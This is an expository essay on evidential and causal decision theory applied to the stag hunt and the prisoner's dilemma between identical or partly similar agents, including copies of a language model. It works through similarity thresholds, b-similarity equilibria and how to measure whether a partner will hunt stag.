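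An evidential agent that is certain its twin will act as it does values stag at 5 and hare at 3 at every value of *x* between 0 and 1. Under the same rule, its probability of hunting stag rises by 0.2 at each step, so even an agent that starts at 0.05 is certain to hunt stag after five steps. This assumes, as models of this kind often do, that deliberation does not change the probability of the twin's act given the agent's own. The one exception is an agent that starts at exactly 0, because probabilities conditional on its hunting stag are then undefined, and so is *V*(stag).

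The result for causal twins depends heavily on their starting beliefs about each other. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that a starting belief of 0.5, which looks natural for an agent with no information, undermines itself. Two friends want to meet at one of two parties. Meeting is worth 3 to each of them at party A and 2 at party B, and missing each other is worth nothing. If you think your friend is equally likely to go to either party, you should suppose that your friend thinks the same about you. But a friend who thinks so will go to A, so you were wrong to give the two parties equal chances. Acting on the self-defeating belief leads to the better party in this example, but in the standard stag hunt it leads to hare, the risk-dominant action.

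### Why aren't the causal twins rich?

Critics of CDT often ask why its followers end up poorer if they choose rationally. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. The same question arises for twins in the comparison prisoner's dilemma, where evidential twins earn 2 each and causal twins earn 1. In the stag hunt, evidential twins earn 5 each, while causal twins earn 3 if each starts with a probability below 0.6 that the other will hunt stag.

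Causalists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Someone who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty got all the money available, because the million was never there. Someone who took one box and found the million could have had $1,000 more. Causalists can say the same of the twin prisoner's dilemma, where each twin who follows evidential decision theory gets 2 but would have got 3 by defecting.

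Only the causalist's defence of the poor agent carries over to the stag hunt. A causal twin that hunted hare could not have had 5, because its partner was hunting hare and it would have got nothing by switching to stag. But an evidential twin that gets 5 has wasted nothing, since it would have got only 3 by hunting hare. The causalist cannot call this a reward for irrationality, because CDT also recommends stag to an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag.

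The argument from results is therefore stronger in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, but it still doesn't show that a causal hunter who chose hare chose wrongly. The evidential hunter earned more partly because its partner was another evidential hunter. A causal agent with the same partner would also hunt stag and get 5 if it knew what the partner would do. An evidential agent that mistook a hare hunter for its twin would get 0. The comparison does show that CDT is incomplete, because two causal twins can reason correctly and still get either 3 or 5, depending on a starting belief for which the theory gives no rule.

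### How a causal agent can still reach stag

An agent can most simply base its initial estimate of what its twin will do on evidence from outside its own deliberation. If copies of the agent hunted stag in seven of ten earlier games like this one, it may reasonably start with a probability near 0.7 that its twin will hunt stag, and CDT then leads it to hunt stag too. No such record could lead a causal agent to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

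An agent without a record needs a rule for choosing among ratifiable acts, and causalists have proposed several. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, Weirich (1986) interprets the philosopher William Harper's rule as discarding acts that are not ratifiable, then taking the one with the highest causal utility at the last moment before choosing. This rule doesn't change what the agent chooses in the stag hunt, because an agent that has drifted towards hare will find hare better at the last moment too. Weirich objects that utilities from that moment are out of date by the time the agent decides, because they leave out the information the decision itself provides.

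Weirich, also a causalist, proposes a two-stage rule. First, the agent discards any act that has a better alternative on the supposition that it does that act, unless a series of further switches, none for the worse, would lead back to the original act. Second, it chooses the remaining act with the highest expected payoff, supposing it does that act. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is discarded because defecting is better given that one cooperates, and no such series leads back to cooperating, so the rule recommends defecting. In the twin stag hunt, both acts survive the first stage, and the rule recommends stag because its expected payoff is 5, compared with 3 for hare. The rule also selects the better act against the nice demon, which Weirich regards as plainly the rational choice.

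The drawback is that the second stage ranks acts much as EDT does, by evaluating each act using probabilities conditional on that act. Weirich admits that philosophers associate this method with EDT, but he justifies it differently. He thinks a rational person wants both acts with good consequences and a life that goes well as a whole, and gives priority to the consequences when the two aims conflict. In the stag hunt, these aims don't conflict after the first stage, since neither remaining act gives the agent a reason to switch.

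A more recent proposal recommends hare. Gallow and the philosopher David Barnett suggest ranking two acts by their degree of ratifiability, which is how much better an act is than its alternative, supposing one does it. According to Gallow, an agent should welcome news that its act improves matters and ignore news about how good things already were. Against the nice demon, the degrees are 1 for the worse act and 2 for the better one, so the proposal selects the better act. In the stag hunt, they are 5 − 3 = 2 for stag and 3 − 0 = 3 for hare. These equal the losses from deviating alone, which make hare risk-dominant. Gallow's theory is meant to give the same advice whatever the agent expects to do, so it recommends hare even to a hunter who is nearly certain that it and its twin will both hunt stag.

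This looks like a serious drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by the philosopher Jack Spencer that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent is going to do, even though that act has better prospects than any other given the information it carries. Stag in the twin hunt fits that description. The encyclopedia treats how to choose among several ratifiable acts as an open problem for CDT.

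A causal agent can avoid the problem if it acts before anyone copies it. Many causalists grant that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem should become disposed to take one box, even though taking one box will be irrational when the time comes. Similarly, an agent that settles its habits before being copied causally influences both players, because both copies will inherit those habits. If it commits itself to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, each copy will later have a causal reason to break the commitment, but if it commits itself to hunting stag, each copy will expect the other to hunt stag, and CDT will recommend doing the same.

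## Objections to inferring the other's choice from one's own

Evidential twins choose stag by mirror reasoning, in which each agent infers the other's choice from its own because the two are alike. This reasoning assumes that the agents will choose alike, that each may therefore compare only the outcomes in which their choices match, and that each can do this while its own choice is still open. Critics have disputed all three assumptions. Most were writing about the prisoner's dilemma, where mirror reasoning leads to a dominated action, and some of their objections depend on that dominance.

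### The fallacy of the twins

In *Game Theory* (2007), Ken Binmore calls mirror reasoning the "fallacy of the twins". He attacks what is essentially Hofstadter's argument that two rational players must choose alike, so each should cooperate. In a review of Axelrod's work, Binmore credits the argument to the psychologist Anatol Rapoport.

Binmore objects that comparing only the outcomes in which both players act alike is the right way to analyse a different game from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that Alice and Bob are genetically identical, and that we want to know which inherited behaviour would best promote their biological fitness. One gene fixes what both of them do, so there is really only one player, and the comparison makes sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose independently. Alice can't assume that Bob will copy whatever she does, because one of his two actions is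 irrational and he is supposed to be rational. Assuming only that they will probably match doesn't help, because in Binmore's view any correlation means that they are not choosing independently, and so are not playing the prisoner's dilemma.

Binmore finds the same mistake in a popular argument for voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, but 10,000 votes might, so people say a voter should count the votes of everyone who thinks, and will therefore vote, the same way. Binmore answers that these people won't change their plans if the voter stays at home.

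Defenders of mirror reasoning can reply that "independently" has two meanings. Two choices are causally independent if neither affects the other, and evidentially independent if learning one gives you no information about the other. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that game theorists readily separate the two when a third player is watching. In an example of Aumann's, player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 may have gone to the same business school, but not what the school teaches. Player 3 can reasonably expect them to act alike without thinking either influences the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn extends this to the players themselves, who may regard their own choices as effects of a common cause. For two copies of a language model, their shared weights are an obvious candidate for that cause.

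Bonanno also identifies the assumption that excludes mirror reasoning, which is that a player must hold the same beliefs about the other's choice whichever of their own actions they are considering. The usual definition of a rational choice in a game includes this assumption, mostly without stating it. Bonanno concludes that beliefs that violate it may be far-fetched but are not necessarily irrational.

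Most decision theorists would still side with Binmore. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that the majority reject evidential reasoning because it mistakes correlation for causation. But the standard example of this mistake, which they repeat, is cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is a dominated action, and the stag hunt has no dominated action.

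The dispute over Bonanno's requirement therefore matters less in the stag hunt. When a hunter who plans to hunt stag and expects its copy to do the same considers switching to hare, it compares 5 with 3 whether it assumes the copy would keep hunting stag or switch too. Of the four actions in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, only hunting stag can be the better choice under both assumptions. Cooperating is better only if the copy would switch too, while defecting and hunting hare are better only if the copy's choice would stay the same.

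Another objection applies to the prisoner's dilemma but not to the stag hunt. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, argues that a decision to cooperate is unstable, because a prisoner who becomes convinced that her partner will match her silence does better by confessing. In the stag hunt, a player who becomes convinced that her partner will hunt stag still does best by hunting stag, so her decision is ratifiable and does not have this instability.

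Binmore's remark about the voters still applies. If a hunter has good evidence that its partner will hunt hare, hunting stag won't change the partner's choice, and the hunter will get nothing.

### The charge of circularity

The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green have examined arguments from symmetry in detail. Collins summarises the general idea as saying that the players' shared rationality reduces the four possible outcomes to two, in which both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Critics can accept this and still ask why it favours stag, since both outcomes are equally symmetric.

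Gold and Colman describe the result as a vicious circle, because each hunter's reason for choosing stag depends on the other's. The standard assumptions of game theory, which Colman (2003) lists in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, do not break the circle. They are that the players maximise their expected payoffs given what they know and believe, and that both this and the details of the game are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

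The problem does not come from risk, since it also arises in a simpler game called Hi-Lo, where neither action is safe. Two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. In experiments, virtually everyone chooses High. But the standard assumptions give a player no reason to do so, because High is better only if the other player chooses it. Harsanyi and Selten's principle of preferring payoff-dominant equilibria restates this choice without explaining it, and Harsanyi later abandoned the principle.

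Comparing the two matching outcomes raises another difficulty. Suppose that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational, as most game theorists believe. To imagine both players cooperating, Alice has to imagine herself acting irrationally. But she expected Bob to match her only because both were rational, so she no longer has grounds for expecting it. Bonanno argues more generally that a player who imagines taking a different action must either keep their beliefs about the other player and suppose that they themselves would be acting irrationally, or suppose that they would still be rational and change those beliefs.

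In the stag hunt, a hunter who plans to take stag can imagine, without contradiction, that both players are rational and that each takes hare because it expects the other to. It can therefore compare the two matching outcomes as results that rational players might reach. But this comparison doesn't explain why they should reach the better one, so the circularity charge succeeds against any argument that relies on shared rationality alone.

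Two rational players make the same choice because each gets the right answer, but two copies with the same input also do so when both get it wrong, provided that neither draws on chance. An agent can therefore believe "if I hunt hare, so will my copy" without supposing that hare is the rational choice. Bonanno reports that Bicchieri and Green ask whether the laws of nature could force two players' choices to coincide even though neither choice causes the other. They suggest that this is possible, by analogy with quantum experiments in which measurements on two distant particles are correlated. Two deterministic programs with the same code and the same input are a more ordinary example.

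For such copies, "if I hunt stag, so will my copy" is also true. The hunter can then assign 5 to hunting stag and 3 to hunting hare without circular reasoning. Evidential and causal decision theory still disagree about whether these are the right numbers to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that formal work on the twin case has exposed subtle assumptions about rationality on both sides, but that each view still has committed supporters.

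### Choosing and predicting at the same time

A deliberating agent treats its choice as open. In mirror reasoning, the agent also treats that choice as evidence of what a copy will do or has already done. But if the copies are bound to match and one has already moved, the other's choice seems settled too.

Binmore raises a similar objection to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He thinks it contradictory to suppose together that Alice moves after the predictor, Bob, that Bob knows what she will choose, and that she has more than one choice. A defender can answer that the agent may still have more than one choice in a weaker sense. A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, but it still has to compute that output, and may do so by comparing several actions. Until it finishes, it has no output from which to infer what its copy did.

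Leslie imagines seeing a snake creeping up on his exact double and inferring that another snake is creeping up on him. Nobody would call that inference a fallacy, but he makes it from something he has observed. A hunter deciding between stag and hare has no such observation, because its evidence about the other hunter's choice is its own act, which it has not yet performed.

Some philosophers and economists have concluded that an agent can't predict its present choice. Bonanno collects several statements of this view. The economist George Shackle thought a decision would be "empty" if the agent could foresee it, and the philosopher Isaac Levi coined the phrase "deliberation crowds out prediction". Spohn held that a model of a decision must not assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. The restriction applies only to the present choice. The economist Itzhak Gilboa observes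 that you can be quite sure today that you won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow, because tomorrow's decision is in effect made by a different agent.

This view does not rule out mirror reasoning. Someone deciding when to go home can believe "if I leave the office at four, I will not be stuck in traffic" without any opinion on whether they will leave at four. Bonanno uses this example to explain the philosopher Keith DeRose's view that such plain conditionals are the ones that matter in deliberation. A hunter can likewise believe "if I hunt stag, my copy will too" without any opinion on whether they will hunt stag.

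Levi and Spohn say that an agent cannot predict its own act while deliberating. In the stag hunt, this restriction creates more trouble for causal decision theory than for evidential decision theory. A causal hunter needs to estimate how likely its partner is to hunt stag. If it is certain that their choices will match, that estimate is also a prediction of its own act, even when it is based on a record of what earlier copies did. An evidential hunter needs only the probability of its partner's choice given each act it could choose itself.

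### Matching and mismatching pennies

Even if we accept that copies choose alike, a different kind of objection concerns what "alike" means. Suppose two copies each show one side of a penny and cannot communicate. In the matching game, each gets 1 if they show the same side and 0 otherwise. In the mismatching game, each gets 1 if they show different sides and 0 otherwise.

Strangers who toss their coins can expect 1/2 in either game. Copies with identical inputs and no source of chance always show the same side, so they get 1 in the matching game and 0 in the mismatching game. Private random numbers help a little. If each copy shows heads with probability *q*, they differ with probability

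2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is highest at *q* = 1/2, where it is also 1/2. If their random number generators start from the same seed, the copies draw the same numbers and are back at 0. The table gives the most that each copy can expect.

| What the copies have | Matching game | Mismatching game |
|---|---|---|
| Identical inputs, no private chance | 1 | 0 |
| Identical inputs, private random numbers | 1 | 1/2 |
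| Different player numbers | 1 | 1 |

But these are the same game under different names. If we swap the labels "heads" and "tails" on the second player's coin, every match becomes a mismatch. Game theorists normally assume that renaming a player's actions makes no difference, yet here it can change a pair of copies' payoff from a certain 1 to a certain 0. Whether the copies benefit from being alike depends on physical details that the payoff table leaves out, such as which word each program prints.

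Copies can solve the mismatching game, in which they need to choose differently, if one is told that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2. Both can then follow the rule "player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails". But because their inputs now differ, sharing a rule no longer guarantees that they will act alike. Twins in the prisoner's dilemma who had player numbers could likewise follow a rule under which one cooperates and the other defects.

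Communication helps only if something already distinguishes the copies. Without private randomness or different inputs, each copy receives the same message it sends. With private randomness, each can draw a ten-digit binary number and send it to the other. The copy with the lower number then shows heads, and the other shows tails. They draw the same number only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

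In the stag hunt, as in the matching game, copies do well by acting alike. Unlike either penny game, the stag hunt has payoffs that distinguish the two actions. "The action that yields 5 if we both take it" refers to stag whatever the actions are called, while no such description separates heads from tails. Copies that choose by comparing payoffs can therefore still coordinate if the labels change.

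The objection still applies to copies that respond to something else, such as the order of the options. Suppose that A's prompt lists stag first, B's lists hare first, and the model always picks the first option. The copies follow the same rule but choose differently, so A gets 0 and B gets 3, an average of 1.5. Both could have had 3 by hunting hare. If A reasons that its copy will do as it does, it needs to know whether the copy will also hunt stag or also pick the first option. Neither superrationality nor evidential decision theory settles this, because the answer depends on how the model makes its choices. It also takes measurement to find out how often real copies make the same choice when they need to choose differently.

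### Grounds for stag without correlation

Some theories recommend stag without treating one player's choice as evidence of the other's. As Gold and Colman explain team reasoning, a player asks "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?", and then does their part in the best joint outcome. Caring about the partner's payoff doesn't have the same effect. If each hunter values both payoffs equally, the break-even probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but two hunters who expect each other to hunt hare still have no reason to switch. A team reasoner avoids this problem by ranking pairs of actions, and the pair in which both hunt stag ranks highest.

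A team reasoner still needs to know whether the partner reasons the same way. The economist Michael Bacharach used ω for the probability that a player reasons as a member of the team. If team reasoners hunt stag and everyone else hunts hare, a team reasoner has an expected payoff of 5ω, while a hare hunter gets 3 regardless. The plan therefore raises the pair's total payoff only if ω is above 3/5, which is the ordinary break-even probability. Gold and Colman also doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires a self-interested agent to think as part of a team.

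In Stackelberg reasoning, which Colman developed with Bacharach, a player reasons as an individual and chooses as though the other could foresee the choice and would make the best reply. A partner who foresaw stag would hunt stag, giving the player 5, and one who foresaw hare would hunt hare, giving 3, so the player hunts stag. A player who reasons this way defects in the prisoner's dilemma, because a partner who foresaw cooperation would defect. Gold and Colman stress that the player need not believe that the partner can foresee the choice. Without that belief, however, the method gives the player no assurance that the partner will hunt stag, unless the partner uses it too.

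Copies can get that assurance more easily than strangers can. An agent that knows from its past behaviour that it uses team or Stackelberg reasoning can infer that its copy does too. The agent has this evidence before it makes the present choice, so a causal decision theorist who allows self-prediction has no objection to the inference.

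## How similar two agents must be for stag to be the better choice

Most agents will meet partners that are only partly like them, rather than twins that are certain to match. An agent that accepts evidential reasoning therefore needs to know how similar a partner must be for stag to be the better choice. This depends on what the partner does when it does not act like the agent. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have made different assumptions about this, so "60% similar" means different things depending on the assumption.

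### The probabilities that matter

Write *q*(stag) for the probability that the other hunts stag given that the agent does, and *q*(hare) for the probability that the other hunts stag given that the agent hunts hare. With the standard payoffs, the evidential values are

- *V*(stag) = 5 × *q*(stag)
- *V*(hare) = 3 × *q*(hare) + 3 × (1 − *q*(hare)) = 3

so stag is better when *q*(stag) is above 3/5. This is the break-even probability again, now applied to a conditional probability. The other number, *q*(hare), drops out because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does.

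In the comparison prisoner's dilemma, both probabilities matter:

- *V*(cooperate) = 2 × *q*(cooperate)
- *V*(defect) = 3 × *q*(defect) + 1 × (1 − *q*(defect)) = 1 + 2 × *q*(defect)

Cooperating is better when *q*(cooperate) exceeds *q*(defect) by more than 1/2, so an evidential agent in this game needs its own choice to greatly change what it expects the other agent to do. In a stag hunt, an agent only needs to expect that its partner will hunt stag if it hunts stag too, whether or not its choice changes that expectation.

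Either game can therefore be the harder one, as three imaginary partners show. In the table, "joins in" means hunting stag or cooperating.

| Partner | Joins in if the agent does | Joins in if the agent does not | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting stranger | 0.9 | 0.9 | Stag (4.5 against 3) | Defect (2.8 against 1.8) |
| Wary imitator | 0.55 | 0 | Hare (3 against 2.75) | Cooperate (1.1 against 1) |
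| Close copy | 0.95 | 0.05 | Stag (4.75 against 3) | Cooperate (1.9 against 1.1) |

The agent should hunt stag with the stranger, even though the stranger's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's. It should not hunt stag with the imitator, whose behaviour depends heavily on the agent's, because the imitator joins in too rarely to justify the risk of hunting stag alone.

### A partner that sometimes copies

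One simple model of partial similarity supposes that the other makes the same choice as the agent with probability *s*, and otherwise hunts stag at some base rate *m*. Then

*q*(stag) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

Setting this above 0.6 and solving for *s* gives the condition for stag, when *m* is less than 1:

*s* > (0.6 − *m*)/(1 − *m*)

| Base rate *m* | Stag is better when *s* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
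| 0.3 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0 |

Similarity can thus make up for a lack of ordinary trust, and vice versa. The agent needs 60% similarity if its partner would otherwise always hunt hare, but only 20% if the partner would otherwise toss a coin. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, the share choosing stag fell from 47% to 20%, which would have raised the *s* that a hunter needed from about 0.25 to 0.5.

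Trust cannot replace similarity in the comparison prisoner's dilemma. There *q*(cooperate) is *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* and *q*(defect) is (1 − *s*)*m*, so the difference is *s*. Cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/2, whatever *m* is. The base rate cancels because defecting gains 1 whether the other agent cooperates or defects. In prisoner's dilemmas where these gains differ, *m* has some effect.

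An agent still needs a value for *m*. Kundu and colleagues found that when language models reason about a partner that is partly like them, they mostly assume it plays its independently rational strategy in the remaining cases. In the prisoner's dilemma that strategy is to defect, so *m* is 0. In the stag hunt either action can be rational, so the assumption doesn't determine *m*.

Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, set *m* by requiring it to match how people actually play. Each player in their theory has a personal value of *s*, and *m* is the share of the whole population that takes the cooperative action. In their example, the share of players with a value of *s* or less is √*s*, so the average *s* is only 1/3.

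With the standard payoffs, this population cannot settle on hare. If everyone hunts hare, *m* is 0, and the roughly 23% of players with *s* above 0.6 do better by switching to stag. Their switch raises *m* to 0.23 and lowers the threshold for *s* to 0.48, so more players switch and *m* rises to 0.30. The threshold then falls again, and this continues until everyone hunts stag. If every player instead had an *s* of 1/3, nobody would switch first and hare would persist. If a few agents expect to be copied, their choice of stag can therefore lead many others that don't expect this to choose stag too, provided *s* varies enough across the population and everyone knows how it varies.

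### The b-similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues define similarity in terms of changes of strategy. Suppose two players both use strategy *x*, and one of them considers switching to *y*. That player believes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and keep to *x* with probability 1 − *b*. The two are in a *b*-similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain from any such switch. Writing *u*(*y*, *x*) for the payoff from playing *y* against *x*, the condition is that for every *y*

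*u*(*x*, *x*) ≥ *b* × *u*(*y*, *y*) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(*y*, *x*)

When *b* is 0, the other player never makes the same switch, and the condition defines a Nash equilibrium in which both use the same strategy. When *b* is 1, the other player always makes the same switch, and the condition selects the strategy that is best if both use it, as Roemer's Kantian equilibrium does. Values between 0 and 1 combine these two conditions.

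When both players hunt stag, each gets 5. A player who switches to hare gets 3 whether or not the other follows, so both hunting stag is stable at every *b*. When both hunt hare, each gets 3. A player who switches to stag gets 5 if the other follows, which has probability *b*, and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5*b*. Both hunting hare is therefore stable only if 5*b* is at most 3, or *b* is at most 3/5.

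We also need to check switches to mixed strategies. A player who moves from hare to hunting stag with probability *y* expects the other to hunt stag with probability *by*, and so expects

3(1 − *y*) + 5*by*²

This curve bends upwards when *b* is above 0, so its highest point is at one end, where the player either stays with hare or switches fully to stag. The same is true whatever strategy the players start from. The mixed equilibrium, which pays 3 on average, therefore stops being an equilibrium when *b* is above 0. A player who switches from it to stag expects 5 if the other player follows and 3 if the other player keeps mixing, for an average of 3 + 2*b*.

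The same calculation for the comparison prisoner's dilemma gives a single threshold of 1/2. Two cooperators keep cooperating if 2 ≥ 3 − 2*b*, which means *b* is at least 1/2. Two defectors keep defecting if 1 ≥ 2*b*, which means *b* is at most 1/2.

| Similarity *b* | Stable in the stag hunt | Stable in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both stag, both hare | Both defect |
| Between 1/2 and 3/5 | Both stag, both hare | Both cooperate |
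| Above 3/5 | Both stag | Both cooperate |

Players who are 55% similar cannot get stuck at mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can get stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt. A hunter who switches from hare to stag alone loses 3, while a player who switches from defection to cooperation alone loses only 1, so the hunter needs more assurance that the other will switch too. Two players already hunting stag need no similarity to continue, so similarity matters in the stag hunt only for getting a pair to switch from hare to stag.

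Kundu and colleagues present the concept mainly as a description of how language models reason, and note that using it as advice requires accepting evidential reasoning to some degree. For a hunter who reasons causally and expects the other to hunt hare, hunting hare is stable at every *b*.

### What near-copies can lose

Since exact copies are rare, it matters whether a small shortfall in similarity can do much damage. Kundu and colleagues prove that it cannot when there are two players. Let *R* be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, which is 5 in the stag hunt. In any *b*-similarity equilibrium, each player gets at most

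*R*(1 − *b*)

less than both would get from the best common strategy.

The proof considers a player deciding whether to switch to the best common strategy. With probability *b*, the other player follows and the first gets the best common payoff. Otherwise, the first player gets at worst *R* less. The expected payoff from switching is therefore at least the best common payoff minus *R*(1 − *b*). In equilibrium, the player has no reason to switch, so the current strategy must have at least this expected payoff.

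At *b* = 0.9, this guarantees two hunters at least 4.5 each, and at 0.99 it guarantees 4.95. At *b* = 3/5, the largest possible loss is 2, which is what two hare hunters each lose by not hunting stag. Above 3/5, the formula overstates the loss in this game, because in the only remaining equilibrium both hunters get 5. Kundu and colleagues show that the loss is also zero when *b* is close enough to 1 in any game whose best common strategy is clearly better than all others, including those close to it.

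The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows, because every other player has to follow. With *n* equally similar players, the largest possible loss is *R*(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹). In Bob Wolf's button game, refraining pays ten times as much as pushing, but only if all twenty players refrain. If they all intend to push, *b* must be above about 0.89 for them to switch to refraining.

That figure assumes that the other nineteen decide separately whether to follow. Copies of one language model might instead all change their choices together or not at all. If so, refraining would be better whenever *b* was above 0.1. For a group, one therefore needs to know whether the others' choices would change together, as well as how similar each pair of agents is.

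Symmetric games with two players and two actions, such as the stag hunt, always have a *b*-similarity equilibrium, but some other games have none, which is a technical weakness of the concept. Kundu and colleagues give a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which matching actions give each player 1, winning gives 2 and losing gives −2. If both players choose rock, switching to paper gives 2 when the other player stays and 1 when the other follows. The average is 2 − *b*, which is more than 1 for any *b* below 1. The same reasoning rules out both players choosing paper or both choosing scissors, and mixed strategies also fail if *b* is above 0.

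### When an unlike partner does the opposite

The psychologist Ilan Fischer's theory of subjective expected relative similarity uses a different measure. A player estimates the probability *p* that both will make the same choice, and assumes that with probability 1 − *p* they will make opposite choices. Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, extend the theory from the prisoner's dilemma to all games with two players and two actions. In the stag hunt, it compares

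- stag: *p* × (shared stag) + (1 − *p*) × (lone stag)
- hare: *p* × (shared hare) + (1 − *p*) × (lone hare)

and recommends stag when *p* is above

(lone hare − lone stag) / (lone hare − lone stag + shared stag − shared hare)

With the standard payoffs, Fischer's threshold is (3 − 0)/(3 − 0 + 5 − 3) = 3/5, the same as for the *b*-similarity equilibrium. The two agree because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does. If a hare hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 4 instead, perhaps because there is less competition for hares, the game is still a stag hunt, since 5 is more than 4. Fischer's threshold then rises to 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, while the threshold above which hare is unstable in the *b*-similarity equilibrium remains 3/5.

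| Game | Threshold for *b* | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard stag hunt | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Stag hunt with 4 for a lone hare hunter | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Comparison prisoner's dilemma | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The difference comes from what each theory assumes about a partner that doesn't match. For two players who currently hunt hare, the *b*-similarity test compares switching to stag with staying at hare, where both get 3, so the extra payoff for hunting hare alone doesn't affect the result. In Fischer's theory, a hare hunter whose partner doesn't match it always meets a stag hunter, so raising that extra payoff makes hunting hare more attractive.

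The scales also have different zero points. When *b* is 0, the partner's choice is independent of the agent's. When *p* is 0, the partner always does the opposite. Independence is the special case *p* = 1/2, where the partner is equally likely to make either choice. A partner that copies with probability *s* and otherwise tosses a coin matches the agent with probability (1 + *s*)/2. Fischer's 60% threshold in the standard stag hunt is therefore equivalent to the 20% threshold when *m* is 0.5, and his 75% in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to *s* = 1/2. Telling an agent that it is "60% similar" to another without naming the scale leaves out information that can change its choice.

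Fischer's measure also assumes that a match is equally likely whichever action the agent takes. A partner that hunts hare 90% of the time regardless of what the agent does will match the agent 90% of the time if the agent hunts hare, but only 10% of the time if the agent hunts stag. No single value of *p* describes both cases, and an agent that used *p* = 90% would wrongly choose stag.

Fischer and Savranevski tested the theory on people who had just briefly met a stranger, and report that perceived similarity and the payoffs together accounted for the participants' choices. They used the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the battle of the sexes, in which the players' interests conflict, but did not test a stag hunt, in which both players get their highest payoff from the same outcome. They expect similarity to matter in games like the stag hunt only to the extent that people see the players'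 interests as conflicting.

### Beliefs, values and mistakes

Other researchers use nearly the same formulas but give the weight a different meaning. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study people who value playing *x* against *y* at

(1 − *κ*) × *u*(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × *u*(*x*, *x*)

where *κ* is their "degree of morality". With two players, this is the payoff that Kundu and colleagues assign to a switch, with *κ* in place of *b*. Both hunting hare is therefore an equilibrium for two such people only while *κ* is at most 3/5.

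But *κ* measures part of what these people value, not what they expect. They care partly about their own payoff and partly about doing what would be right if everyone did it. A hunter with a *κ* of 0.7 who is certain that the partner will hunt hare still prefers stag, valuing it at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 against 3 for hare. This hunter then gets nothing, but has made no error by their own standards. By contrast, an agent with a *b* of 0.7 that keeps hunting stag alone has evidence that *b* is too high, and should lower it.

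Alger and Weibull find that when people cannot see each other's preferences, the *κ* that would survive evolution equals the "index of assortativity", the probability that someone of a very rare type meets another of the same type. The index is 0 when people meet at random and 1/2 for siblings. Since 1/2 is below 3/5, siblings with these preferences could still both hunt hare. If agents only ever met exact copies of themselves, the index would be 1, and hare would not be stable.

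In the prisoner's dilemma example, two cooperators get 5 each, two defectors get 3 each, a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Players always defect up to *κ* = 1/4 and always cooperate from *κ* = 2/3. Between those values, the probability that they cooperate rises with *κ*. In the stag hunt, by contrast, players with any *κ* above 0 never randomize in equilibrium, because randomizing leaves too many of them hunting stag alone.

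Daley and Sadowski interpret the weight as a measure of magical thinking, in which people act as though their own choice made the other player's more likely to match it. They treat this as a cognitive error, but note that evidential decision theorists would recommend the same behaviour. Their evidence includes a prisoner's dilemma experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. People cooperated less often when they knew the other player's move, even if that move was to cooperate, than when both moved at once. Magical thinking would explain this result, because people who feel that their choice might sway an undecided partner have no reason to cooperate once the partner has moved. If people cooperated only to return a favour, they should have cooperated more often when they knew the other player had cooperated.

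The theory also predicts that groups with more magical thinking will cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas and have stag as their only equilibrium in a wider range of stag hunts. Observing that people hunt stag isn't enough alone to tell whether they hold a belief about similarity, a moral preference or a mistaken sense of influence, since all three can lead to that choice.

### The quantity to measure

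With the standard payoffs, whether stag is the better choice for an evidential hunter depends on *q*(stag), the probability that the partner hunts stag given that the agent does. The other measures matter through what they imply about *q*(stag). If both agents normally hunt hare, *b* equals *q*(stag), because either agent can only change by switching to stag. If a hare hunter's payoff depends on whether the partner also hunts hare, the choice also depends on *q*(hare).

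The agreement rate is a more familiar statistic, and Kundu and colleagues use it for most of their benchmark comparisons, but it can be badly misleading here. Suppose two pairs of agents each play the stag hunt 100 times.

| | Both stag | Only A stag | Only B stag | Both hare | Agreement rate | B's stag rate when A hunts stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious pair | 0 | 3 | 2 | 95 | 95% | 0% |
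| Bold pair | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 71% |

The cautious agents agree far more often, but almost always on hare. In the three games where A hunted stag, B did not. In the bold pair, B hunted stag in 50 of the 70 games where A did, so stag is the better choice for A.

These games need to have the same payoffs as the game the agents will face in use, and give each agent the same prompt it will receive there. The agents' random draws must also be generated the same way.

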